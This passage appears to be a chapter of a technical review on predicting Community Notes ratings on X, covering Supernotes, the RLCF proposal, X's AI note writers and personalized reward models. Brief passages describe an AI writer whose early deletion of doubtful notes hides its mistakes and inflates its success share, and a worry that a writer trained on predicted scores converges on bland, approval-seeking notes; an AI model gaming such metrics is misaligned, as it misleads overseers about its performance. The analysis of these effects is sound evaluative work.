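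The same method also makes the score jump when a probability crosses 50%. Suppose some raters have a factor of +1 and the others −1, μ is 0.2, all rater intercepts are 0, and everyone votes either "helpful" or "not helpful". The raters at +1 have a 90% chance of approving a note.

| Chance that raters at −1 approve | Intercept from likeliest votes | Expected intercept from sampled votes |
|---|---|---|
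| 55% | 0.80 | 0.525 |
| 45% | 0.30 | 0.475 |

If the program uses the most likely votes, a small change in the prediction for one side turns near-perfect agreement into a partisan split. If it samples votes instead, the same change moves the score by only 0.05.

Sampling works only if the network is calibrated, meaning that events it assigns a 60% probability happen about 60% of the time. A network that assigned 80% to a favourable vote when the true probability was 60% would still identify the most likely vote correctly, but its sampled votes would be favourable too often. De and colleagues plotted predicted probabilities against observed frequencies for each of the three votes and found no systematic over- or underconfidence.

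A good overall calibration plot can still hide errors that matter for bridging. Suppose three quarters of raters are at +1 and 80% of them would approve a note, while nobody at −1 would. A network that gives every rater a 60% chance of approving is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of all raters do approve. But it puts the note's intercept at 0.40, just enough for Helpful status, instead of the correct 0.20. Ruling out this error requires checking calibration separately on each side of the axis, but the plots in Supernotes pool all the raters.

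Sampling also adds noise. With the 60%, 10% and 30% probabilities above and a panel of 100, chance alone would typically move the intercept by about 0.045. The program could avoid this by giving each member their expected rating, which is 0.65 in that case. A least-squares fit to the expected ratings equals the average result over many rounds of sampling. De and colleagues report results only for sampled votes and most likely votes.

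### Tests on past ratings

The team used 2.1 million public ratings of English-language notes from 2023 onwards. They sorted the ratings by date, trained the network on the first 80%, used the next 10% to adjust its settings and tested it on the last 10%. They removed notes from the later periods that people had already rated in an earlier one. The network therefore had to predict ratings of new notes in a later period, which is harder than predicting ratings hidden at random. The test does not cover people without a rating history, for whom the two rater numbers would be missing or close to zero.

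The way De and colleagues computed each rater's factor and intercept may have made the test slightly easier. To keep out information from the future, they used only ratings available up to the end of the relevant period. For a rating in the test period, the factor and intercept may therefore already reflect the vote that the network is supposed to predict. This would matter little for a rater with hundreds of ratings, but more for one with a dozen.

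The network reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 0.71 and 0.72 for two linear models. AUC measures how well a model separates two groups. If the groups are ratings that were "helpful" and ratings that were not, AUC is the chance that the model assigns a higher probability of "helpful" to a random rating from the first group than to one from the second. Guessing gives 0.50.

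The linear models do worse partly because they add the effects of the note and the rater together. They can learn that a certain kind of note is popular and that a certain rater is generous, but a higher rater factor shifts their prediction in the same direction for every note. When raters disagree politically, the same rater factor should raise approval of some notes and lower approval of others. The neural network can learn this interaction, as well as more complicated patterns in the text. De and colleagues did not test a network without the rater's two numbers, so it is unclear how much of the 0.85 comes from knowing who is voting.

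Individual errors could also build up when the program combines the votes, so the team tested the final scores. They predicted scores for 2,000 notes from the test period and checked whether the note with the highest predicted score on each post also had the highest score from real ratings. It did in 70% of cases, 1.94 times the rate expected from guessing.

| Notes on the post | Best note identified | Random guess |
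|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 33% |
| More than 3 | 49% | 25% or less |
| All posts | 70% | about 36% |

Accuracy falls sharply on posts with more than three notes, but is still about twice the chance rate, which is also lower for these posts. Accuracy relative to chance is lowest on posts with two notes. Some apparent mistakes may come from errors in the real scores. A note with few ratings has a noisy intercept, and the algorithm's penalty lowers it if the votes come mostly from one side, so the note with the highest score may not be the one a larger group would have preferred.

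All these tests use notes that people wrote, whereas the program has to rank notes written by GPT-4o-mini. Human notes differ in obvious ways, such as whether they cite sources, stay polite and address the point. The candidates mostly share a neutral tone, come from the same few notes and have already passed the filters, so ranking 100 of them probably depends on finer distinctions than choosing the best of three human notes. The network could also give higher scores for features such as tidy grammar, which signal care in a human note but appear in nearly every machine-written one. The historical tests don't measure the network's accuracy on machine-written notes, so the case for using it to rank them depends on the experiments with people.

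### Tests with people

In the main experiment, 42 adults from the United States, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, compared Supernotes with existing notes. Each participant saw 12 posts from a pool of 100, each shown with two unlabelled notes in random order. They rated both notes, chose the more helpful one and answered questions about qualities such as sourcing and clarity. This produced 1,008 ratings, with about five people judging each post.

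To imitate live use, De and colleagues gave the program only the notes and ratings available one hour after a post received its third note. They compared the resulting Supernote with the existing note that had the highest score. They excluded posts where a note had already reached Helpful status, and kept a post only if its Supernote had a predicted score above 0.40 and above that of the best existing note. The experiment therefore covers only posts where the Supernote was predicted to do better than the existing notes, and the team does not report what share of posts met the score conditions.

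Participants preferred the Supernote over the existing note in 75.2% of comparisons (95% interval 71% to 79%). When they had rated both notes "helpful", they still chose the Supernote 68.9% of the time. Supernotes averaged 0.76 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the existing notes averaged 0.58. Supernotes also did better on all five questions about quality, with the largest differences in important context and good sources.

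This comparison favours the Supernote for several reasons unrelated to predicted votes. The Supernote can combine facts and links from several notes, and a language model has tidied its prose. The existing note may also be weak, since the program chose it before many people had voted. The preference rate is also not a bridging score, because it pools both political sides. If 95% of one side and 55% of the other preferred the Supernotes, the pooled figure would still be 75%, and De and colleagues do not give separate figures for the two sides.

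A smaller follow-up experiment tested the selection step separately. Twenty new participants, again evenly split by political leaning, each compared Supernotes with randomly chosen GPT-4o-mini candidates on 20 of 40 posts. Both texts came from the same model and prompt, so the random candidate had the same advantages in style and could also combine several notes. Participants preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time (95% interval 57% to 66%), which is 11.5 percentage points above an even split. In the main experiment, the whole system was 25.2 points above. The two experiments used different posts and compared Supernotes with different texts, so the figures can't be subtracted, but a good deal of the success against human notes probably comes from the drafting.

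De and colleagues also split the cases by whether the two texts used the same existing notes. Participants preferred the Supernote 62.4% of the time when the source notes differed (interval 57% to 68%) and 59.1% of the time when they were the same (interval 50% to 68%). The second interval barely excludes an even split, if at all. The evidence that the program chooses good material is therefore stronger than the evidence that it chooses better wording of the same material.

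The 61.5% is the best available measure of the predictor's value, but it includes the effect of the filters, since the team describes the competing note simply as a random output of the drafting step. Like the Habermas Machine's ablation, it also doesn't show whether one general quality score would have worked as well as individual predictions. A follow-up study could test this by rerunning the selection with the same rater factor and intercept for every panel member and asking people on both sides of the axis to compare the winning notes from the two runs.

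### Predicted scores above 0.40, measured scores of 0.32

De and colleagues also used the participants' votes to estimate Community Notes scores. They placed participants on X's axis by showing them ten more notes on US politics that had sharply divided X's raters. The Supernotes averaged 0.32 (95% interval 0.31 to 0.33) and the best existing notes averaged 0.24 (0.23 to 0.25). The team presents this as evidence that the Supernotes appeal across political lines.

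Every Supernote in the experiment had a predicted score above 0.40, but the average score measured from participants' votes was 0.32. The average prediction was therefore at least 0.08 higher than the measured average, and the gap is larger if many predictions were well above 0.40. Based on the participants' votes, the average Supernote would not have reached Helpful status. The paper does not make this comparison, though it directly affects how far the predictions can be trusted.

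The highest of many uncertain predictions tends to be too high, so some drop is likely after selection. Supernotes selected this way three times. The team chose the prompt whose candidates had the best predicted scores, the program chose the best of 100 candidates, and the team then kept only posts where that candidate scored above 0.40. The network may also overrate machine-written prose in general.

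But the participants were not Community Notes raters. De and colleagues paid them to judge assigned notes in a survey, while contributors on X choose what to rate. If participants were more forgiving than X's contributors towards the ten divisive notes, the scoring procedure could also have penalized the Supernotes, because it would have classed the participants as lenient raters and discounted their approval of all other notes.

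The small number of ratings matters less than one might expect, because random errors in five-vote scores largely cancel in an average over 100 notes. However, the penalty on large intercepts lowers scores systematically, whereas De and colleagues describe the fit for predicted votes as plain least squares, without a penalty. Under the penalties published in 2022, if five raters with factors of +1 or −1 all give adjusted ratings of 0.40, the fitted intercept is 0.39 when they split three to two, but only 0.07 when all five are on the same side. The average over panels of five drawn from an evenly divided pool is about 0.37. The penalty could therefore explain roughly 0.03 of the gap, though the exact amount depends on the participants' actual factors.

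The existing notes' score of 0.24 may also not be comparable with the Supernotes' score. The team first ran the algorithm on X's public ratings and fixed the resulting parameters. They then estimated the participants' factors and intercepts from their votes on existing notes, and used their votes on the Supernotes to score the Supernotes. If the existing notes kept their original parameters, as this description suggests, their scores come from X's raters and the Supernotes' scores come from the participants. This might explain why participants rated the Supernotes 0.18 higher on average while the two scores differ by only 0.08. The participants' direct choices between the notes are easier to interpret.

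How much the gap matters depends on how the predictions are used. Choosing the best draft only requires predictions in the right order, so adding 0.1 to all of them would do no harm. To decide whether a note is good enough to publish, the values themselves must be accurate, because X uses a fixed threshold of 0.40. The experiments support the ordering to some extent, but they give little reason to treat a predicted score of 0.40 as equivalent to an actual one.

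### What two numbers can say about a rater

The rater factor and intercept are available for any contributor with a voting history, and X's algorithm uses the same two numbers to compute real scores. For notes on partisan politics, they probably contain much of the information needed to predict ratings. They are quite stable for active raters, since one vote hardly changes a value based on several hundred votes.

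Two people with the same factor and intercept always get identical predicted probabilities, however different they are in other ways. If their numbers match, the model makes the same predictions for a doctor and an accountant on every medical note, and for a rater who opens each link and one who never does. From a written opinion, a model can instead learn where a person stands on the particular question, including questions that have little to do with left and right.

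Goyal and colleagues measured one of the missing traits, how closely a rater's votes track note quality. They randomly split each person's ratings into two halves and measured the trait in both. The two measurements correlated at 0.41 among people with at least 20 ratings and 0.89 among those with at least 500, so the trait is a lasting difference between people. Adjusting for the rater factor reduced the first correlation only to 0.39. Yet including the trait in the factorization lowered the error on held-out ratings by just 2.6%, so the two numbers alone seem to predict single votes almost as well. But the notes in that test already had other ratings, from which the algorithm could learn each note's quality and position. A predictor working from text alone has no such ratings, so omitting rater traits could reduce its accuracy more.

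A rater factor near zero is especially ambiguous because it may belong to a moderate, to someone whose main disagreements lie on another axis, or to a newcomer. Goyal and colleagues explain that the algorithm pulls factors towards zero when it has few ratings, so it treats new raters as neutral until their ratings indicate otherwise. A uniform random panel will contain many raters with few ratings. Among those with at least 20 ratings in the six months that Goyal and colleagues studied, 44% had about 20 to 50, and only 5% had 500 or more. The most active raters have far more influence on real note scores because they cast far more votes. A panel drawn uniformly from all raters therefore differs from the group that would have judged the note on X, even if every individual prediction is accurate.

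A rater's numbers also depend on when the algorithm computes them. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, studied a change in September 2022, when the programme began to tie contributors' privileges to how often their ratings matched the final outcome. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between their votes and the product of rater factor and note factor fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The average factor on the minority side also moved closer to zero. Alimohammadi and colleagues attribute this to minority raters conforming to the expected result, though other changes at the company that autumn may have contributed. The Supernotes training data begin in 2023, so this episode did not affect the network directly. A similar change after training would make the network's learned relationship between rater factors and votes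 inaccurate.

The network also takes only the text of a post as input. Of the 100 posts in the main experiment, 59% included an image, and the team excluded videos. A note's helpfulness can depend on whether it correctly identifies a photograph, and information about the rater cannot replace the missing image. Because Supernotes summarize existing notes, they always arrive later than those notes. Li and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, later proposed that language models write notes themselves while people continue to rate them.

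## AI-written Community Notes on X: from proposal to deployment

Supernotes used predicted votes to choose among drafts and left the language model that wrote them unchanged. In 2025 Li and colleagues, a group that included three members of X's Community Notes team, proposed using such predictions to train the model that writes the notes. X opened Community Notes to AI writers that September, and by June 2026 X's own AI writer was producing 52% of the notes that reached Helpful status. Its builders trained it on Community Notes data but have not said whether they used the proposed method.

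### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

Li and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). A language model writes a note, and a reward model predicts how various types of users would rate it. A program uses the predicted ratings to compute the note's expected intercept, which serves as a predicted bridging score. Training then adjusts the language model to write notes with higher scores. The procedure is ordinary RLHF with this score as the reward.

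A trained writer could produce a good note on the first attempt, whereas Supernotes has to score 100 drafts for every post. But Li and colleagues expected that a writer rewarded only for its notes' predicted intercepts would converge on a safe, bland style, and they suggested also rewarding new kinds of framing or research. They did not build or test the system.

Under the proposal, AI and human notes enter the same pool, and only people's ratings determine which ones X displays. A wrong prediction can waste raters' time or keep a good note from being written, but it can't by itself get a bad note published. This safeguard requires enough raters, and Li and colleagues warned that language models could write more notes than volunteers could read. Much of the system X later built reduces the number of ratings needed.

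### Rules for AI writers

X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025 through its AI Note Writer API, which lets outside developers' programs fetch posts, submit notes and see how raters respond. Miller and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes for X's owner, SpaceXAI, described the rules a year later.

A new program must pass three checks on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model that X trained on past rating tags and outcomes to predict whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. The bar is fairly low, since a program passes this check if at least 30% of its notes score above the 20th percentile of past Helpful notes and no more than 30% score below the 5th percentile.

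After that, the program's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is its Helpful notes minus those raters reject as "Not Helpful", divided by all its notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Among human notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict, 10.4% are Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful, for a hit rate of 1.4%. By the published formula, an AI writer with that record could submit only five notes a day. A developer who can predict what raters will approve can therefore submit far more notes.

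The API sorts posts into four feeds according to how strongly users have signalled that a note is needed. The smallest has about 430 posts a day and the largest about 24,400. Posts reach the largest feed sooner, at a median age of three hours instead of ten, but a much smaller share of them get a Helpful note. Programs must build a record of successful notes to use the larger feeds. Of the 65 accounts that had started the entry checks, 32 later published notes and 19 were still active when Miller and colleagues wrote.

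### How the Community Writer chooses what to submit

X's own program, the Community Writer, uses the same interface and quotas as the others. It first filters posts with a small neural network, the Notable Post Model, which estimates whether a post will receive a Helpful note from anyone, based on the post's text, its author's history and counts of views, likes and replies. The program skips this filter for the smallest feed and keeps only 17% of posts from the largest.

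Two language models then research each remaining post, and either can decline to write. One is Grok 4.20 with a detailed prompt. The other is CN Grok, a version of Grok trained further on Community Notes data and given a much shorter prompt. Each model writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion uses best-of-n selection to pick one draft from each model.

The selected drafts go through a series of filters. The Helpfulness Rejector, another Grok model trained on Community Notes data, predicts whether a note will reach Helpful status on a particular post. It can search the web and open the cited pages, so, unlike the network in Supernotes, it can check a note's claims. The program samples its judgement five times and applies a more lenient threshold where users have shown more demand for a note. A separate filter compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the sources. If a note says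 a photograph is old, for example, the source must contain the same photograph.

The Helpfulness Rejector uses direct prediction rather than the per-rater prediction that Li and colleagues had proposed. None of the components that Miller and colleagues describe estimates how raters on each side would judge an unpublished note.

The program considers raters' viewpoints only after people have begun to rate a note. The API groups the ratings into three bins, according to whether the rater's factor is negative, neutral or positive. For each bin, it reports the number of "helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful" votes and the tags raters chose. The Deletion Model, a logistic regression, uses these counts to predict the note's final status, and the program withdraws notes that are unlikely to become Helpful.

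The regression includes products of its inputs as well as the inputs themselves. A model that only adds up votes might treat six approvals from one side much like three from each, but the product of the two sides' approvals is zero in the first case and nine in the second. The program checks for new ratings every 60 seconds. It can delete a note after three or four ratings if the model's confidence is very high, and it applies a lower confidence threshold from the fifth rating onwards.

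Early deletion saves volunteers' time but hides some of the model's mistakes. If the program deletes a note after four ratings, nobody learns whether the next twenty would have justified keeping it. Miller and colleagues tested the model on past notes with known outcomes and found that its predictions improved as more ratings arrived.

### What the builders have not disclosed

Miller and colleagues write that CN Grok was trained using information about what people had found helpful, with the aim of improving its research, judgement and presentation. They do not name the training algorithm or the reward. X may have trained it on predicted intercepts, as in RLCF, on the output of a direct predictor, or on examples of successful notes, so the Community Writer is not yet evidence that RLCF works.

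SpaceXAI has released the program's code, including the prompts and the training code for the Notable Post and Deletion models. Miller and colleagues evaluate those two models separately but give no accuracy figure for the Helpfulness Rejector, the component closest to a reward model. They also don't explain how they handled undecided notes when training it, although such notes can mislead a direct predictor.

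When drafts from both writers pass every filter, the program submits CN Grok's, and on a random 10% of posts it may also submit Grok 4.20's. Comparing those pairs would show whether training on past ratings produces better notes than a detailed prompt does, but Miller and colleagues don't report the result.

### Keeping the training data in step with use

A model trained on old records can fail because the records differ from the data it receives in use. The Notable Post Model is especially exposed to this problem because a post that will eventually have a million views may have only 2,000 when the program has to decide whether to write a note. Training the model on final view counts would teach it to rely on information that is not yet available. The Community Writer therefore records every feature each time a post appears in a feed and trains on those records. The training posts also come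 from the feeds, so they resemble the posts the model will evaluate.

The Deletion Model has a similar problem, since it must act on a handful of ratings while the historical notes have complete sets. Miller and colleagues reconstruct each past note's rating counts at up to ten points during its first 30 ratings and train the model on these partial counts. The model can then learn, for instance, how often a note recovers after two early rejections.

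To keep up with changes in raters' preferences, another filter gives a language model the 100 most recent Helpful notes and the 100 most recent notes that raters rejected or the program deleted because of their ratings. The model is instructed to reject a new draft only if it repeats a specific, identifiable fault. X publishes note outcomes after a 48-hour delay, so the program uses its own recent submissions, whose results it can see immediately. The filter can therefore react to a new kind of mistake within hours, without retraining, but it can't use other writers' recent failures.

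New events can also make a draft outdated. If the program first processes a post within 45 minutes of publication, it can try again after a 45-minute delay, when users may have suggested sources. It also considers revising its own undecided notes after one hour and three hours.

These are sensible precautions, but Miller and colleagues don't measure what each contributes. They also froze the code, models and feeds during their four-week evaluation. This makes the results easier to interpret, but the results can't show how quickly the predictions deteriorate over a longer period.

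### Results for June 2026

From 2 to 29 June, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful, but received only 22% of all ratings. These shares imply that its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to become Helpful as other notes, and that it produced nearly four times as many Helpful notes per rating. Some of this efficiency comes from early deletion, which stops weak notes from collecting more ratings.

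| Feed | Posts in feed | Posts with a draft | Posts with a submitted note | Posts with a Helpful note | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 | 10.5% |
| Large | 64,627 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 | 7.9% |
| XL | 181,702 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 | 9.6% |
| XXL | 682,889 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 | 10.5% |

Across all four feeds, 9.3% of the posts with a submitted note gained a Helpful one. This success rate is similar for each feed, even though the feeds are very different, because the program applies stricter thresholds to the larger ones. Overall, the program submitted notes on only a fifth of the posts for which it had a draft.

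Ten out of eleven of the program's notes do not become Helpful, partly because many never get the ten ratings they effectively need, so the program has not necessarily misjudged them. Suppose half of the notes stay below ten ratings and 19% of the rest become Helpful. The overall success rate is then 9.5%, and even a perfect forecast of raters' opinions could not raise it above 50% unless the program also chose more visible posts. The Notable Post Model helps by learning which posts get too little attention. But the published totals do not separate the program's unseen notes from those that raters saw and disliked.

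A fairer comparison includes only notes with at least ten ratings or some other clear outcome, such as rejection or deletion. Among these notes, the Community Writer had a higher Helpful rate than other AI writers, but the difference was only modestly significant (p = 0.037). The other AI writers worked mostly on the two smaller feeds, where promising posts are easier to find. The Community Writer's filters may therefore do more to find usable posts among hundreds of thousands than to improve each note.

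### A field test by outside researchers

Li and Bakker at MIT ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compares its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. Neither author works for X, but both had co-written the RLCF proposal with X staff, and they were evaluating a system they had built.

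The AI note writer in this test was not trained on ratings. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to include left, centre and right-leaning outlets. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The ClaimOpinion model then screened the note. The test therefore shows what prompting and a light filter can achieve without a purpose-built reward model.

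Before any adjustment, 18.0% of human notes reached Helpful status, compared with 13.1% of AI notes. AI notes often appear later, because X gives AI writers access to a post only after enough users have flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Across the whole sample, human notes collected a median of 51 ratings and AI notes a median of 22. Late notes are at a disadvantage because X's algorithm pulls the intercepts of notes with few ratings towards zero. Li and Bakker tried several ways of adjusting for this.

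| Notes compared | AI notes rated Helpful | Human notes rated Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Written within 60 minutes of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Written within 30 minutes of each other | 21.6% | 20.7% |

Only the first two differences are statistically reliable. The minimum-rating comparisons partly select for successful notes, because a note that becomes Helpful is visible to everyone and can then attract more ratings. Matching notes by time avoids this problem, but the 60-minute comparison retains only 190 of the AI notes. With similar exposure, AI and human notes seem about equally likely to become Helpful. Raters clearly rejected a smaller share of the AI notes, with 1.1% ending as Not Helpful compared with 4.1% of the human notes.

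Li and Bakker also recomputed the intercepts using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but significant advantage. X's own scores were less favourable to the AI notes, which scored higher in 46.4% of pairs (95% interval 42.8% to 50.1%) when Li and Bakker gave every post equal weight, though this comparison does not correct for late submission.

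### Ratings from left, right and centre

The responses of raters with different viewpoints matter more for a bridging system. Li and Bakker classified raters with factors below −0.15 as left and those with factors above 0.15 as right, then averaged each group's share of "helpful" votes across notes.

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 11.5 |
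| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 12.8 |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 5.6 |

All three groups gave the AI notes more favourable ratings, but the advantage is only half as large on the right. Li and Bakker's main statistical model describes the pattern in more detail. For a rater with factor f, it estimates the AI advantage, on the rating scale from 0 to 1, as

0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f².

The advantage of AI notes over human notes is 0.104 for a centrist and 0.100 for a rater at −0.5, but only 0.013 for a rater at +0.5. It becomes negative beyond about +0.55, so strongly right-leaning raters would prefer the human notes. The model restricts the advantage to a smooth curve, which makes its values at the extremes uncertain. Even so, part of the right may like AI notes less than the averages for the three groups suggest.

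The size of the AI notes' advantage also depends on who chose to vote. Among people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71.0% of comparisons were ties, 15.8% favoured the AI note and 13.2% favoured the human one. If the wins on each side were similar in size, the average difference is less than 0.03, far below the 0.10 in the main model. People who rate several notes on a post may be unusual, but much of the 0.10 gap probably comes from different people rating the two kinds of note.

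Raters tagged the AI writer's notes as having good sources more often than human notes (58.2% against 51.2%), and less often as argumentative or biased. The AI writer's main weakness was deciding when to write a note. Among unfavourable or lukewarm ratings, 36.6% of those on AI notes included the tag "not needed", compared with 25.7% of those on human notes. The AI writer often corrected jokes and opinions as though they were factual claims. It also skipped some posts for lack of evidence, and 12% of these later received a Helpful note from a person.

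These results cast some doubt on how much trained prediction adds for this task. A writer working from prompts, with one small filter, roughly matched human notes when exposure was similar. Its raw Helpful rate of 13.1% is above the Community Writer's 9.3%, but the two figures come from different months and feeds, with different numbers of competing notes. Only a randomized comparison on the same posts could show which approach is better.

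### AI writers' share of visible notes

AI writers now supply a large share of the notes that X's users see. Soon after the API opened, a Tow Center analysis in Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of visible notes each day. From the start of September to 18 November 2025, the most prolific contributor was an AI account with 1,143 notes, Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to the news outlet Indicator.

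Indicator described the people behind the AI writers as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. But Miller and colleagues reported in September that X's own AI writer, which runs from several accounts, produced more than half of all Helpful notes in June. X still leaves the final judgement to its raters, but its employees now design the algorithm that scores notes, the rules for AI writers and the largest AI writer.

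The growth in AI-written notes has added to the total without obviously driving human writers away. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of Helpful notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June, 42% of posts with a Helpful note had no human note, and 30% had no AI note.

The most detailed independent analysis is the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), which uses public data from September 2025 to March 2026. It found that 18.0% of AI notes became Helpful, compared with 8.9% of human notes, and that AI writers needed 304 ratings per Helpful note, compared with 908 for human writers. These figures seem to contradict Li and Bakker's raw result, but the R Street analysis pools all posts. AI writers mostly avoid some tasks that people do, such as flagging cryptocurrency spam, and they cannot add notes to posts they consider accurate.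 Part of the difference therefore reflects the choice of posts.

The institute prefers another measure, the share of Helpful notes among those that received a verdict, which was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes. This is a poor measure of bridging because it leaves out undecided notes, including those that one side liked and the other did not. A writer can also raise this share by deleting doubtful notes before raters reject them. The institute also estimates that about 6,200 of 7,040 AI notes with few ratings would become Helpful if enough people rated them. This assumes that they would do as well as notes that already had a verdict, which seems optimistic because many would divide raters and never receive one.

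### The pull towards easy topics

Predicting approval affects which subjects get notes as well as how writers word them. The Notable Post Model selects posts where a Helpful note is likely, so a post with a false claim that divides raters is less likely to be selected. In the largest feed, filtering reduces the program's coverage of posts with Helpful human notes from 73% to 56%, which means the Community Writer skips about a quarter of the posts in that feed that have such notes.

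The quota gives outside developers a similar incentive. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) describes its effect on an AI writer built by Renée DiResta, who has studied rumours over several election cycles. When a false story spread that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution, contributors proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts. Her program's note received five ratings, and only about 2% of the notes had become Helpful when she checked. She has since had the program write about health to keep up its ratings. Raters respond well to its notes on harmless subjects such as the causes of body odour, but badly to notes on the safety of COVID vaccines.

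AI writers can still do better than people on political subjects. The R Street analysis found that 15.8% of AI notes on politics became Helpful, compared with 5.7% of human ones. But NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sources, found visible notes on just 13 of 189 posts with false claims about the US midterm elections in October 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). That count combines human and AI notes and doesn't show how many of the other posts had proposed notes that failed to win agreement.

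### Revising notes with real feedback

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, a different use of AI in which Grok drafts a note when an experienced contributor flags a post. Raters can suggest changes as well as vote, and Grok then decides whether to write a new version. The system collects comments from actual raters, much as the Habermas Machine collected participants' criticisms of its first statement.

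*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions of collaborative notes on 10,600 posts up to 5 May. Only 1.8% of versions became Helpful, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes from the same period. At most about 3% of the posts therefore got a Helpful collaborative note. Lack of attention is again a major cause. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters across all versions, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. Each new version also starts without ratings, and only 41% of those who rated the first version returned to rate the second.

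Later versions had higher intercepts than first drafts, which De, Slaughter and colleagues take as evidence that the feedback helps. Chance could explain part of the improvement. X replaces a note more readily when raters have judged it Not Helpful, so some of the replaced drafts will have scored low by bad luck, and new ratings would tend to be higher even if the text had not changed. The Habermas Machine study controlled for a similar problem by ignoring some groups' critiques, but Collaborative Notes has no such control group.

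The suggestions could still be valuable training data because they record why someone objects to a note. However, nearly half contain neither a link nor a checkable claim. The people who make suggestions have also cast an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for people who rate other notes, and their rater factors are more polarized. A reward model trained on their suggestions would learn the objections of unusually active and polarized contributors, who may want different things from a note than the much larger group whose votes usually decide its status.

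## Reward models that learn a vector for each rater

Supernotes took its two numbers per rater from X's scoring algorithm, so its network has little information about people who have rated few notes. Researchers who want chat assistants to suit individual users have built reward models that learn a vector for each person during training, usually from pairs of answers in which that person marked a favourite. These models are meant to personalise answers rather than find ones that opponents agree on, but a model that can predict how a thousand different people would judge a new text could also predict the ratings of a panel.

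### Features from the text, weights from the rater

Most of these models share one formula. The reward of answer y to question x for rater u is

r_u(x, y) = w_u·φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y).

Here φ is a neural network, usually a language model with a small added layer, that reads the question and the answer and outputs K numbers called features. A feature might track brevity or warmth, but training determines what it measures. The vector w_u contains the rater's K weights, which in many versions are positive and add up to 1. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that this rater prefers one to the other.

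Suppose answer A has features (2, 1) and answer B has features (1, 3).

| | Features | Reward for Rater 1, weights (0.8, 0.2) | Reward for Rater 2, weights (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | (2, 1) | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Answer B | (1, 3) | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Rater 1 favours A by 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of choosing it. Rater 2 favours B by 1.4, which gives an 80% chance of choosing it. A shared model trained on equal numbers of comparisons from both would learn only that B wins about 60% of the time.

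Community Notes also multiplies a rater's numbers by an item's numbers, but a note has no usable numbers until people rate it. The reward model computes an answer's numbers from its text, so it can score a new answer for every known rater as soon as a policy writes it. It still needs data about each new rater.

The two models are the same equation when there are two features and each rater's weights add up to 1. The rater's factor is w_u1 − w_u2, the text's intercept is (φ_1 + φ_2)/2, and the text's factor is (φ_1 − φ_2)/2. The reward is then the intercept plus the product of the two factors. The raters in the example have factors of +0.6 and −0.6, and the intercepts are 1.5 for A and 2.0 for B. A network that computes φ would therefore produce something like a note intercept for texts that nobody has rated, though the correspondence is less neat with more than two features.

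### Estimating a newcomer's weights

The methods differ mainly in how they use a person's past choices to make a prediction. In group preference optimization (GPO; Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a transformer, the type of network behind language models, receives some of a group's earlier judgements as examples and predicts the group's judgement of the next answer, without fitting any weights to that group. PAL (Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives each rater an ideal point, a mixture of a few prototypes shared by all raters. An answer scores higher the closer its features are to that point.

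Variational preference learning (VPL), published by Poddar and colleagues in 2024, uses an encoder to turn a person's comparisons into a latent variable, a short vector with a measure of uncertainty. The reward network takes this vector as an extra input. When people supply few comparisons, the encoder can produce nearly the same vector for everyone, and the reward network learns to predict rewards without using it.

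Two methods from 2025, LoRe and PReF, use the simplest form of the formula. Both learn K shared reward functions from a training population, then fit only the K weights for each new rater. PReF starts from a singular value decomposition, which is similar to the factorization in Community Notes, and penalizes large weights. With eight reward functions and weights that add up to 1, each rater has only seven free numbers to fit, so a few comparisons might be enough.

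In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) criticize these methods for estimating each person's weights in isolation and as a single best guess, even when they have little data about that person. Their method, variational reward factorization (VRF), represents each rater as a bell-shaped distribution in a space of preferences.

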